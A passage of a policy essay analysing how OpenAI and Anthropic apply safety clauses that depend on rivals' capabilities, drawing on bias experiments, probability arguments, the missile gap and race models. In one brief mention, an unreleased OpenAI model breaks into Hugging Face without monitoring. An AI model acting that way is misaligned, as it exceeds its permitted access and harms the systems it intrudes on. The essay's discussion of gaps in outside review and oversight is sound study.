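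Companies also have reasons not to find that a competitor's system is comparable, even when that finding would be convenient. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, and investors are likely to pay more for a company that leads its field. OpenAI would be reluctant to say publicly that a competitor's model was as capable as its own. Readers can check a company's finding under its safety policy by comparing it with what the company tells investors about its competitors.

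A company can avoid these clauses most easily by deciding that its own model falls below the relevant capability threshold, which requires no finding about rivals. If OpenAI decides that its model is below High, it doesn't need section 4.3 to justify weaker safeguards. If Anthropic decides that it neither has a highly capable model nor is about to develop one, neither commitment to delay applies.

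### Experiments with identical evidence

People can reach a convenient conclusion without being dishonest. In the early 1990s Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer gave pairs of students the same 27 pages of testimony, police reports and maps from a real Texas lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist sought $100,000 from a driver. They randomly assigned one student in each pair to be the plaintiff and the other the defendant.

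Before bargaining, each student privately guessed what a judge who had read the same file had awarded, and earned a bonus for a close guess. The pair then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement and lost money for every five minutes they took. If they failed, the judge's award applied. On average, students playing the motorcyclist guessed about $14,500 higher than those playing the driver, and the settlements they considered fair were about $17,700 higher. Skewed guesses lowered their chance of a bonus, so they probably believed their guesses.

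The researchers then tried to reduce the gap, with mixed success:

- In an experiment published in 1995, some students learned their role only after reading the file. Their guesses differed by about $6,900, compared with $18,600 for students who knew their role from the start. Only 6 percent of pairs failed to settle, down from 28 percent.
- Students who read about the bias beforehand were just as biased. They expected to find it in their opponents but not in themselves.
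- Writing an essay in favor of the opponent's case did not help either.
- Listing the weaknesses in their own case reduced the gap from about $21,800 to $4,700, and the share of pairs that failed to settle from 35 to 4 percent.

The first result suggests that much of the bias arises while people read, as they look for whatever helps their side. An OpenAI employee who starts reading about a competitor already knows which answer would help OpenAI.

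Babcock, Loewenstein and Xianghong Wang found a similar bias in real pay negotiations when they asked the presidents of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania to name districts comparable to their own. Average salaries in the districts the union presidents chose were about $700 higher than in those the school board presidents chose, a difference of more than 2 percent at a time when annual raises were below 5 percent. Neither side had to invent a figure, because each could choose which districts to compare. OpenAI could similarly choose which tests to use in judging whether two companies' safeguards are comparable.

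### Auditors and other paid experts

Professional training doesn't remove the problem. In a 2002 study, Max Bazerman, Loewenstein and Don Moore gave 139 professional auditors several ambiguous accounting cases. Some imagined that the company in the case had hired them, while others imagined working for a firm that did business with it. The first group was on average 30 percent more likely to find that the company's accounts followed the rules. These auditors were only role-playing, whereas a real client can also reward an auditor with more work.

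A field experiment in Gujarat, India, examined what happens when auditors no longer depend on their clients. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to test a different system on a random half of 473 factories. The researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and their factories reduced their pollution.

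The researchers introduced these changes together, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed. Some of the false reports under the old system were also probably deliberate. The results are therefore better evidence about how to design an audit than about unconscious bias.

### How far this applies to expert committees

Unlike the students, an AI company's reviewers know the subject, have weeks rather than minutes, and often took the job because they worry about catastrophic risk. Such people might err toward caution. They also work together, so one can catch another's mistake.

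Expertise alone is not enough, however. In a 2013 study, Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess how dangerous certain offenders were. All of them had the same files, but those who believed they were working for the prosecution gave higher risk scores than those who believed they were working for the defense. The difference was larger on a test that required more subjective judgment than on one based mostly on facts such as age and past convictions. The term "comparable safeguards" is vague, so applying it also requires a great deal of subjective judgment.

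A committee corrects random mistakes better than it corrects a bias its members share. Suppose each member's estimate contains a random error with standard deviation *s* and a common bias *b*. Averaging *n* estimates reduces the random error to *s*/√*n* but leaves the bias at *b*. With nine members, the random error falls by two-thirds. The members would agree more closely, but their answer would be just as biased, and they might be more confident in it.

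There is some evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic have both made convenient mistakes, although about their own models. OpenAI was not monitoring the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's explanation that the company had underestimated what the model could do. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic left its bioweapon filters off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. In August Anthropic disclosed this and downgraded its own February assessment. Both mistakes saved the company effort until someone discovered them, but two such mistakes don't prove a bias, since an unbiased company would also sometimes underestimate risks.

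Self-interest does not settle every decision, since both companies have also reached conclusions that went against their commercial interests. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. It paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold, which it described as part of a slowdown to meet stricter safety standards. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced on November 30 that it had paused the general release of new advanced models. But a finding about a rival leaves more room for doubt than these decisions did, because here the companies were judging risks that they could observe directly and that the public would blame them for.

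### Whether the existing checks would work

The public announcement that section 4.3 requires would give critics something specific to dispute. But OpenAI doesn't have to publish the evidence that the rival's model was dangerous, and Anthropic has no duty to announce that a scenario in Appendix A does not apply.

Disclosure can also make bias worse. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, advisers helped other people estimate the value of coins in a jar and earned more if those people guessed high. The advisers suggested about $20 on average when their conflict of interest was secret and $24 when they had to disclose it. Perhaps they felt freer to exaggerate once they had given a warning. The people they advised did not discount the advice enough to offset the exaggeration. A company that has declared its interest in a finding may likewise feel less need to guard against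 its own bias.

Reputation is one check on self-serving findings. If OpenAI accuses a rival of weak safeguards, the rival has good reason to protest and can publish evidence in its defense. This check is weaker for Anthropic's restraining clauses, because few competitors would complain that Anthropic had overestimated their progress. A competitor might object, though, if Anthropic publicly called its safety unproven.

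OpenAI's employees can request a summary of test results and the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. The summary covers capability levels and safeguards, so it might leave out the evidence about a rival. Anthropic gives the complete Risk Report to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version to its other regular-clearance staff. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised in its policy to give all regular-clearance staff the complete version.

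Anthropic's staff can report violations anonymously, and the board receives quarterly updates on those reports. The company promises to protect people who report violations and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns. Anthropic (2026) publishes a separate policy on such reports and on retaliation. These protections help someone who notices that a published claim about Anthropic is false. But most employees know much less about a competitor, and their pay may depend on Anthropic's success.

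In a 1999 review of research on accountability, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think more evenhandedly if they know in advance that they must explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. Once people have committed themselves, they tend to look for arguments in their own defense. Anthropic asks colleagues for criticism before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, which is the right order. It asks them to find weak methods and missing evidence, a task much like the one exercise that reduced bias among Babcock's students. OpenAI requires its safeguard reports to list "notable limitations", which could serve the same purpose if the list covered reasons to doubt the case against the rival.

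Anthropic must obtain an outside review only when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the report's public version omits information important for judging the overall risk. If Anthropic concluded that its model was not highly capable, it would avoid both this requirement and the commitments to delay. A report with few redactions would not need a reviewer either, even if readers could not check its claims about competitors.

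Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to close part of this gap by requesting a review of any Risk Report. It must also approve the reviewers. But Anthropic asks reviewers for comments within 30 days of sending them the report, so they may finish after the company has acted. Anthropic also commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, but Claude is not independent of the company that developed it.

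OpenAI has promised less. Its Safety Advisory Group "may opt" to consult independent experts about the evidence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, announced that four outside organizations would examine the company's work from inside. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the program falls far short of what OpenAI had promised. Neither company requires outside approval of a finding about a rival.

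### The argument over discretion

Experts were divided over OpenAI's 2025 framework. Fortune reports that several praised the company for voluntarily publishing an updated policy. Others were less satisfied, partly because of the vagueness that *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes. When a standard is vague, it is hard to show that the leaders applying it have broken it.

Anthropic argues that standards should be flexible because nobody can yet specify which tests or protections future models will need. It found its earlier lists of required controls "overly rigid", and it presented version 3.0 of its policy as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). This is a reasonable defense of flexible standards but a weaker defense of letting the company apply them to its competitors. Anthropic partly concedes this, since its policy recommends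 that third parties eventually decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is good enough.

Until then, companies could reduce the temptation. Sharma suggests that boards specify in advance who can pause a launch, what evidence would trigger the pause and who can override it, with the reasons recorded before release. He also suggests that the finance chief estimate how a 90-day delay would affect cash, customers and pay. A company that had already budgeted for the delay would lose less by finding that it was in the lead.

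The experiments also suggest an easy change. When comparing a rival's safeguards with its own, OpenAI could give graders both systems' answers without company names. Graders might still recognize a system by its distinctive refusals, but they would at least start reading without knowing which answers were OpenAI's.

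## Rumor, the standard of proof and the cost of a mistake

Even a reviewer with nothing to gain will sometimes be wrong about a rival, and may find that it meets the trigger when it does not. A company's standard of proof, the strength of evidence it requires before acting, should depend mainly on how much harm such a false trigger would do.

### How sure a company should be

Suppose OpenAI thinks there is a probability *p* that a rival meets the trigger in section 4.3. If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards and is right about the rival, it gains *B*, perhaps because it spends less on monitoring and blocks fewer harmless requests. If it relaxes them and is wrong, the cost is *C*, mostly a higher chance of catastrophe. Compared with leaving the safeguards alone, relaxing them gains *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* on average. This is positive only if

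*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If *C* is nine times *B*, OpenAI should relax its safeguards only when it is more than 90 percent sure. If *C* is 99 times *B*, it should be more than 99 percent sure.

OpenAI doesn't say what probability "rigorously confirm" requires. American civil courts usually ask only whether a claim is more likely than not. That standard suits disputes in which a mistake would harm either side about equally, since the formula gives 50 percent when *B* and *C* are equal. A false trigger under section 4.3 could cost far more than a correct one would save. Adding a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $200 billion disaster costs $200 million on average, so 90 percent may well be too low.

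A company that counted only its own losses would also set the standard too low. If *C* were nine times *B* but OpenAI expected to bear only a third of *C*, OpenAI would go ahead once it was 75 percent confident.

### Several likely facts can make an unlikely trigger

A trigger combines several facts, and a company can be fairly sure of each without being fairly sure that all of them are true. Suppose OpenAI is 80 percent sure that a rival's model has High capability. Assuming it does, OpenAI is 70 percent sure that the model's safeguards fell short when testers tried them. Assuming both are true, it is 80 percent sure that the rival has not fixed the weakness since. The probability of all three is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 45 percent, so the trigger is more likely unmet than met. With equal confidence in each fact, OpenAI would need to be about 97 percent sure of each one to be 90 percent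 sure of all three.

OpenAI has to estimate each figure assuming that the earlier facts hold, because the facts may be related. For example, a company with a very capable model may have spent more on protecting it. So OpenAI should ask how likely this company's High models are to have weak safeguards, since they may be less likely to have them than its models in general.

### What a rumor is worth

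Suppose OpenAI starts out 10 percent sure that a rival meets the trigger, or odds of 1 to 9. Then someone leaks a claim that the rival has been running a dangerous model with its filters off. If such a leak is four times as likely to appear when the trigger is met as when it isn't, OpenAI should multiply the odds by four. They become 4 to 9, a probability of 4/13, or about 31 percent.

Three independent leaks of this quality would multiply the odds by 64. The odds would then be 64 to 9, a probability of 88 percent, still short of 90. But if a newspaper, a blog and a podcast all repeat one leak, the probability stays at 31 percent. To get from 10 to 90 percent on a single piece of evidence, OpenAI would need evidence 81 times as likely to appear if the trigger were true as if it were false. An anonymous tip would not be that strong, though a careful test of both systems might be.

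A claim can seem confirmed just because it is repeated. In December 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a paper reporting that training its V3 model had cost about $5.6 million, and noting that this figure left out earlier research and experiments. After DeepSeek released its R1 model the next month, many news reports treated roughly $6 million as the cost of catching up with OpenAI. Amid the alarm, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. The news reports relied on the same figure from the same paper, often without its caveat, so a competitor who counted them as separate evidence would have overestimated the support for the claim.

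### How one mistake can spread

A single rival is enough to meet OpenAI's trigger, so each additional rival it checks raises the chance of a false trigger. Suppose it checks six rivals, none of which meets the trigger, and has a 5 percent chance of error on each, independent of the others. The chance of at least one false trigger is 1 − 0.95^6, or 26 percent. If it repeated the checks every quarter and the errors were independent each time, the chance would reach 71 percent within a year. To keep the risk at 5 percent in a single round, it would need an error rate below 0.9 percent per rival.

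A false trigger at one company can cause a real one at another. Suppose OpenAI and a rival have both adopted section 4.3, and both have safeguards that score 80 out of 100. OpenAI wrongly concludes that the rival is at 50 and lowers its own safeguards to 60. The rival measures OpenAI correctly, finds that its safeguards are weaker than the rival's own commitments, and lowers its own to 65. The rival's safeguards are now weaker than those OpenAI originally promised, as OpenAI had wrongly concluded at the start.

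*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a similar ratchet in a race to build AI. Each team cuts its precautions slightly in response to the others until none would gain by cutting further, by which point the race may be very dangerous.

The requirement to stay more protective than the rival limits this decline. In the example, the rival cannot go below 60, and OpenAI has to return to a level above 65. If both companies now measured accurately, each would have to stay more protective than the other, so both would keep strengthening their safeguards until one returned to its original commitment.

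For this to work, each company must aim to stay ahead by at least its measurement error. Suppose each company underestimates the other's safeguards by 5 points and sets its own 1 point above its estimate. If the rival is at 80, OpenAI estimates 75 and moves to 76. The rival then estimates OpenAI's level at 71 and moves to 72. Each move lowers the level by 4 points, so after ten moves it has fallen to 40, even though each company believes it is the more careful one. A margin of 5 points would have prevented the decline.

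Anthropic has not promised to stay more protective than its rivals when it uses a marginal risk argument, so no such promise would limit its response to OpenAI's mistake. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards, that could also release Anthropic from its commitment to match competitors' protections. The commitment would no longer apply if OpenAI had a highly capable model and could not show that catastrophic risk was still contained.

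### What happens when the evidence is missing

A company will usually not know whether a rival meets a trigger. OpenAI must then keep its safeguards, because it may relax them only after confirming the facts. Anthropic, however, may continue developing its models, because its commitments to delay apply only when it has clear or strong evidence.

The main argument for OpenAI's approach is that a false trigger could do irreversible harm. The approach also puts the burden of finding evidence on the company that wants a change and can afford to run tests. The drawback is that a rival can hide weak safeguards and win customers from a more careful company, whose restraint may then do little for public safety. If OpenAI found that it could never meet the standard in section 4.3, it might also rely more on its routine reviews, where weaker evidence is enough.

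Anthropic can argue that requiring it to delay whenever it might be in the lead would reward secrecy. A competitor could hide its progress to make Anthropic delay, then overtake it with weaker safeguards. Delaying a leading model unnecessarily would also be a far more serious mistake than adding an unnecessary filter.

But rivals nearly always keep their unreleased models secret, so Anthropic might never have to delay under this commitment, even if it were far ahead. If an unnecessary delay does harm *D* and a delay while Anthropic really is in the lead does good *G*, Anthropic should delay when the probability that it leads exceeds *D* / (*D* + *G*). If "clear evidence" means a 90 percent probability, that threshold is justified only if an unnecessary delay is nine times as bad as a missed chance to use a lead for safety. Anthropic's fear that the least careful developer would set the pace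 is a reason to require some evidence, but it doesn't obviously justify a ratio that large. Anthropic could still choose to pause on weaker evidence.

Anthropic could take a middle course and match the size of its response to the probability. At 60 percent, for example, it might delay one training run for a month while it looked for better evidence, and begin an open-ended delay only at 90 percent.

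### The missile gap

Between 1957 and 1961, American intelligence agencies greatly overestimated how many intercontinental ballistic missiles the Soviet Union had or would soon have. The supposed Soviet lead became known as the missile gap.

| Date of estimate | Estimated Soviet force |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Possibly 500 ICBMs between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers by mid-1961 |
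| June 1961 | 50–100 launchers in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers at that time |

The first two estimates come from *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), a CIA file containing the agency's own review. The June figure appears in a September 1961 memorandum, published by the State Department, that called it "probably too high" and reported that estimates within the intelligence agencies ranged from "a few" to 125. The last row comes from the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*. According to Day's *Of myths and missiles*, the Soviet Union actually had four. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) notes that the United States had 40 by then.

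American analysts monitored the missile's test flights and could estimate its range, accuracy and warhead, but they had only fragmentary evidence of how many the Soviets had built and deployed. A company is in a similar position when it can test a competitor's public model but can't see the models the competitor uses internally.

According to the CIA review, analysts did not conclude from the lack of firm evidence that no missiles had been deployed. This was reasonable while they could see little of the country. But finding nothing is stronger evidence of absence when the search covers more ground. If photographs cover half of the likely areas and missile sites are scattered at random, there is a 50 percent chance of missing a single site but only a 0.1 percent chance of missing all ten if there are ten. By September 1961, analysts believed they had good coverage of more than half of the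 most likely areas, so they could rule out a large force much more confidently than a small one.

Many people also confused what the Soviets could do with what they probably would do. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* explains that the Defense Department estimated the force the Soviets could have until January 1960, when it began to estimate the force they would probably have. The public compared these forecasts with the number of missiles the United States planned to build. A company could make the same mistake by treating the upper end of a rival's possible test scores as its likely score.

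Several of those involved benefited from high estimates. The Air Force stood to gain from a larger Soviet threat, and its estimates were consistently higher than those of the other services. Even in September 1961, its intelligence chief dissented from the lower estimate and put the Soviet force at about 50 launchers. John F. Kennedy used the gap in his 1960 presidential campaign. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and later told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power.

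The agencies had many of the checks that people now recommend for AI companies. They shared their evidence, invited dissent and reopened estimates when new information arrived, and the CIA consulted 40 outside advisers on missiles in 1958 and 1959. These checks did not make up for the poor evidence, and the uncertainty lasted until better photographs arrived. British analysts had very similar raw intelligence. Their estimates of the ICBM program were more accurate because they started from different assumptions, but their estimates of shorter-range missiles were worse.

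Analysts would have preferred to give no figures, but military planners needed them. A company applying a competitor-conditional clause has more freedom, because it can conclude that the facts are not established and keep its safeguards unchanged.

Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the United States entered a dangerous buildup because it believed it was behind. By 1965 it had more than 1,000 ICBMs. The false estimates can't explain all of this, since the buildup continued long after the government had corrected them, but correcting them did not reverse what had already begun.

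### Misjudged AI companies

The estimates of Soviet missiles were too high, but companies can also underestimate a rival. In September 2025 Elon Musk, whose company develops Grok, said that winning "was never in the set of possible outcomes for Anthropic". The following July, after Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, he called Anthropic the leader in AI and said he had been "clearly wrong", according to the ChinaTechNews article *I was clearly wrong* (2026). His first remark was more of a taunt than a forecast, but a company that believed it and had promised to delay while it led could have held back as Anthropic overtook it.

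The observers who rated GPT-5.5 as highly as Claude Mythos Preview for hacking made a similar mistake, which Epoch AI's harder tests later exposed.

News reports can also disagree about which safeguard failed. *I was clearly wrong* attributes the export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to reports that suspected Chinese hackers had gained access to Mythos, while Anthropic's account focuses on the Amazon report about Fable 5's filters. Both may have contributed. A competitor who read only one account might conclude either that Anthropic could not keep intruders out or that its filters were weak, depending on which account it was.

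### Whether knowing more makes a race safer

Better information would prevent some false triggers, but it could also make companies race harder. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*. The team with the highest score wins, and its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. Enmity, *e*, measures how much teams dislike a rival's success. At 0 they don't care who succeeds, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

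A larger *μ* makes capability more important, because a team can gain at most one point by giving up all its safety. With two teams, the model's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What the teams know | *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 42% |

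In the model, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. But AI companies know much about their own abilities, so the other two rows matter more. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the most risk, and a weak team wins only if its rivals are weak too. When teams know everyone's capability, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close, however capable both are. At full enmity the leader's safety equals its lead, up to 1, so a lead of 0.3 means a 70 percent chance of disaster. Whether sharing information makes the race safer therefore depends on enmity and on how much capability matters.

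In this model the best score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to a race between two countries. If one leads by *d* after subtracting its safety, it wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*md*))

where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* is the race's decisiveness. With a lead of 0.1, the leader wins about 52 percent of the time if *m* is 1, 65 percent if *m* is 6 and 99 percent if *m* is 50.

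They prove that whether public or private knowledge of capabilities is safer depends on *m*. In the example they plot, public knowledge is safer when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous above it. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners gains little, so two countries that know they are close have less reason to do it. When small leads decide the race, the same knowledge makes both reckless. They also find that countries take less care if the loser's safety affects the risk as well as the winner's, because each bears the full burden of its own caution but shares the benefit. AI resembles this case, since a model can cause a disaster even if its developer is in second place.

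These results support Anthropic's decision to tie one of its commitments to a clear lead. Evidence that it was far ahead would allow it to be careful, while evidence of a close race could lead every company to take more risk. But nobody has measured *m* for AI, and both models leave out promises like Anthropic's. Both models also deal with knowledge of rivals' capabilities, not their safeguards, so they are less relevant to OpenAI's clause.

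Knowing what rivals are doing may help even when knowing their capabilities does not. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a model of competing firms, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rivals stop, provided the risk of disaster is high relative to profits. When the firms can't monitor each other well, they enter a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the others will quit first. Reliable evidence that a competitor had paused might therefore improve safety more than a precise estimate of its next model's abilities.

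False beliefs about who is ahead could be dangerous too. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the effect named in its title. If that effect carries over to real companies, a false rumor that a rival had pulled ahead could lead them to take more risk.

### Protections against a false trigger

Section 4.3 requires OpenAI to announce an adjustment and share some information about it. It does not set an end date for the adjustment, give the rival a chance to reply or require a later review of whether the finding was right. OpenAI could add all three and allow larger adjustments only when the evidence is stronger.

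| Evidence about the rival | What OpenAI could do |
|---|---|
| One leak, or several reports with one source | Look for better evidence |
| Independent reports, or tests of the rival's system alone | Ask the rival to respond and arrange tests of both systems |
| Recent tests of both systems by the same testers, and the rival's reply | Relax safeguards in one area for a month |
| The same evidence, confirmed by an outside body | Relax them for longer, with an end date |

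At every level, OpenAI should write down the probability that each fact is true and the probability that all of them are true together. This would make it harder to present a possible threat as a probable one, or to treat three fairly likely facts as proof.

Notifying the rival of the finding is an easy way to catch mistakes, such as a test of the wrong version. Suppose OpenAI is 80 percent sure of its finding, and the rival could disprove a false finding 75 percent of the time but never a true one. If the rival offers no rebuttal, the odds that the finding is true rise from 4:1 to 16:1, or 94 percent. If secrecy meant the rival could disprove only 20 percent of false findings, the lack of a rebuttal would raise the probability only to 83 percent. A rival might also use the notice to stall, so OpenAI should set a deadline of perhaps two weeks.

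Temporary changes limit the damage from a mistake. If OpenAI loosens a filter for 30 days at a time, it can correct a false trigger after a month. But it cannot recall model weights it has published or instructions an attacker has already received.

A short trial doesn't justify acting on weaker evidence, however. During the month, OpenAI gains a month's share of *B* if it is right and loses a month's share of *C* if it is wrong. The ratio is the same as for a whole year, so OpenAI still needs to be 90 percent sure. A trial would be worth more if OpenAI could use it to check the finding, but weakening its own safeguards doesn't give it any information about a rival's.

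Someone who took no part in the decision should later check the finding against any new evidence. There will probably be too few cases to calculate a useful error rate. Even after five correct findings in a row, the true error rate could be as high as 45 percent. The reviewer would learn more by examining why OpenAI believed each fact and whether its sources were independent.

Suppose that relaxing safeguards correctly brings 1 unit of benefit a month for a year, that relaxing them wrongly does 9 units of harm a month, and that a test would settle the question in two months, about as long as the testing procedure outlined earlier. If OpenAI can undo the change after a bad result, a mistake would do harm for only those two months, and it should go ahead immediately if it is more than 90 percent sure that relaxing them is correct. If it can't undo the change, going ahead gains 12*p* − 108(1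 − *p*) on average, where *p* is the probability that relaxing them is correct, while waiting for the test gains 10*p*. It should then wait unless it is more than about 98 percent sure. At 92 percent, going ahead would gain 2.4 units on average and waiting would gain 9.2.

Waiting for evidence has the opposite effect for Anthropic. If it has a six-month lead and takes two months to confirm that lead, a third of it is gone before Anthropic's commitment to delay applies. Anthropic could avoid this by pausing its riskiest work while it checks and resuming if it finds a competitor close behind.

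Delay can also harm the public when OpenAI is right about its rival. If criminals are already using a poorly protected model to find software flaws, strict filters on OpenAI's model may keep defenders from finding the same flaws first. But OpenAI could give vetted defenders a less restricted version without lowering the safeguards for everyone else or having to prove anything about its rival.

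## A test case: whether Anthropic held a lead in late 2026

On November 10, 2026, in the second amendment to the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for automated AI research. Before that date, its promise to delay while it was in the lead had been hypothetical. Now it would have to delay if it also had clear evidence that no competitor would soon reach the same point. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the amendment and compares it with earlier versions of the filing.

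### The finding of November 10

On November 2, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Eight days later it wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", and it removed an earlier statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so a competitor who read only the company's safety pages would have missed the change.

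A securities filing is fairly good evidence of what a company believes, because investors can sue over material misstatements in it. But it is also used to sell shares. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed a week later, describes a plan to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, or $56 billion to $63 billion in total. Investors might welcome faster research but not a policy that could require a pause.

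One way to meet the threshold is with a model that could replace Anthropic's research staff. Anthropic wrote in its November 9 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not seem close to being able to do so.

The other way is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Anthropic compares the current pace with the pace it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and with the fastest pace it has sustained without them over at least three generations of models. The trend must also seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

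Anthropic wrote in the system card that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and announced a day later that the company had met it. The word "expect" explains how it could do both. The system card covered one model, while the finding in the filing was based on the company's overall rate of progress and on models it had not yet built.

Forecasts are worth counting because by the time benchmark scores show a faster trend, the research behind them is finished. Anthropic admitted that it noticed one past acceleration only afterward. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast, because it did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

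### Whether any model is "highly capable"

Anthropic's commitments to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross this threshold. That works for the replacement test but is awkward for the acceleration test, because a rate of progress is a property of a research program, not a model.

Anthropic does not yet have a highly capable model under a narrow reading of the policy, because Mythos 5.2 fell short and the finding is not based on current models. Under a broader reading, whichever models are driving the acceleration must be highly capable, because the threshold has been met. Anthropic's statement that the threshold is "intended to reflect" its definition of such models slightly favors the broader reading.

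The difference may not matter for the "in the lead" scenario, which also covers a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop". The future models behind the finding would qualify if they were near enough. Anthropic could hardly argue that they were far off, since it wrote on November 2 of meeting the threshold "imminently". It therefore probably met the part of the scenario that concerns its own models.

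The narrow reading matters more for outside review. Anthropic's duty to obtain a review depends on the models in its Risk Reports, and those models already exist. The company could therefore have a duty to delay because of a model it was about to build, but no duty yet to let anyone check its reasoning. Its next Risk Report is due by about February 2027. If it determines before then that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from automated research than those it has already analyzed, it must publish something within 30 days.

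### What METR could establish with deep access

To apply the scenario, Anthropic has to judge whether a rival is about to cross the threshold. METR had months of access to Anthropic's private data and still could not settle whether Anthropic itself had crossed it, which suggests how hard it is to judge a rival.

In its August Risk Report, which covered models as of July 15, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

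METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models had not. 1.97 is 1.5 percent below 2, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in any of the measurements.

METR's wider assessment, which ran to the end of October, produced these estimates of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving:

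| Estimate | Factor |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of benchmark scores | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores under other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Overall judgment of most of the METR team | About 2; neither 1.3 nor 3 would have surprised them |

The benchmark scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The interval in the first row reflects only uncertainty about each model's score, not about the choice of models. Most of the alternative assumptions in the second row fit the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress was fairly slow for a period before late 2025, which may make the later speed-up look larger than it was.

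METR's "about twice as fast" also uses a different baseline from the doubling in Anthropic's policy. METR compared the recent pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained pace reached without much help from AI. If that pace were 20 percent higher than METR's baseline, Anthropic would need to reach 2.4 times METR's baseline to cross the threshold.

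The cause of the speed-up matters too. METR estimated, very roughly, that AI accounted for 80 percent of the increase by October. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI contributed 0.8, and the pace without AI would have been 1.2. The actual pace would be about 1.67 times that (2 / 1.2), which is below the threshold of double. If the pace had tripled, the ratio would be about 2.14 (3 / 1.4), and Anthropic would be past the threshold.

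Ajeya Cotra reached a firmer conclusion in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), writing that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. She was also judging Anthropic's position in October, while the researchers who leaned the other way were judging its position in July.

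News coverage left out most of this uncertainty. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR had limited its estimate to well-specified tasks, a restriction that a rival relying on the headline would miss.

METR's findings also came late. It published its review on November 5, 113 days after the date the August report covered, and by then Anthropic was already telling investors that it might be about to meet the threshold. The review of Anthropic's February report had a similar delay. METR (2026) published its review of the section on automated research in May, in an original and an updated version, because Anthropic was expected to revise the text. A finding that a competitor would not "soon" cross the threshold could easily be out of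 date by the end of a review this long.

### OpenAI's scores and research agents

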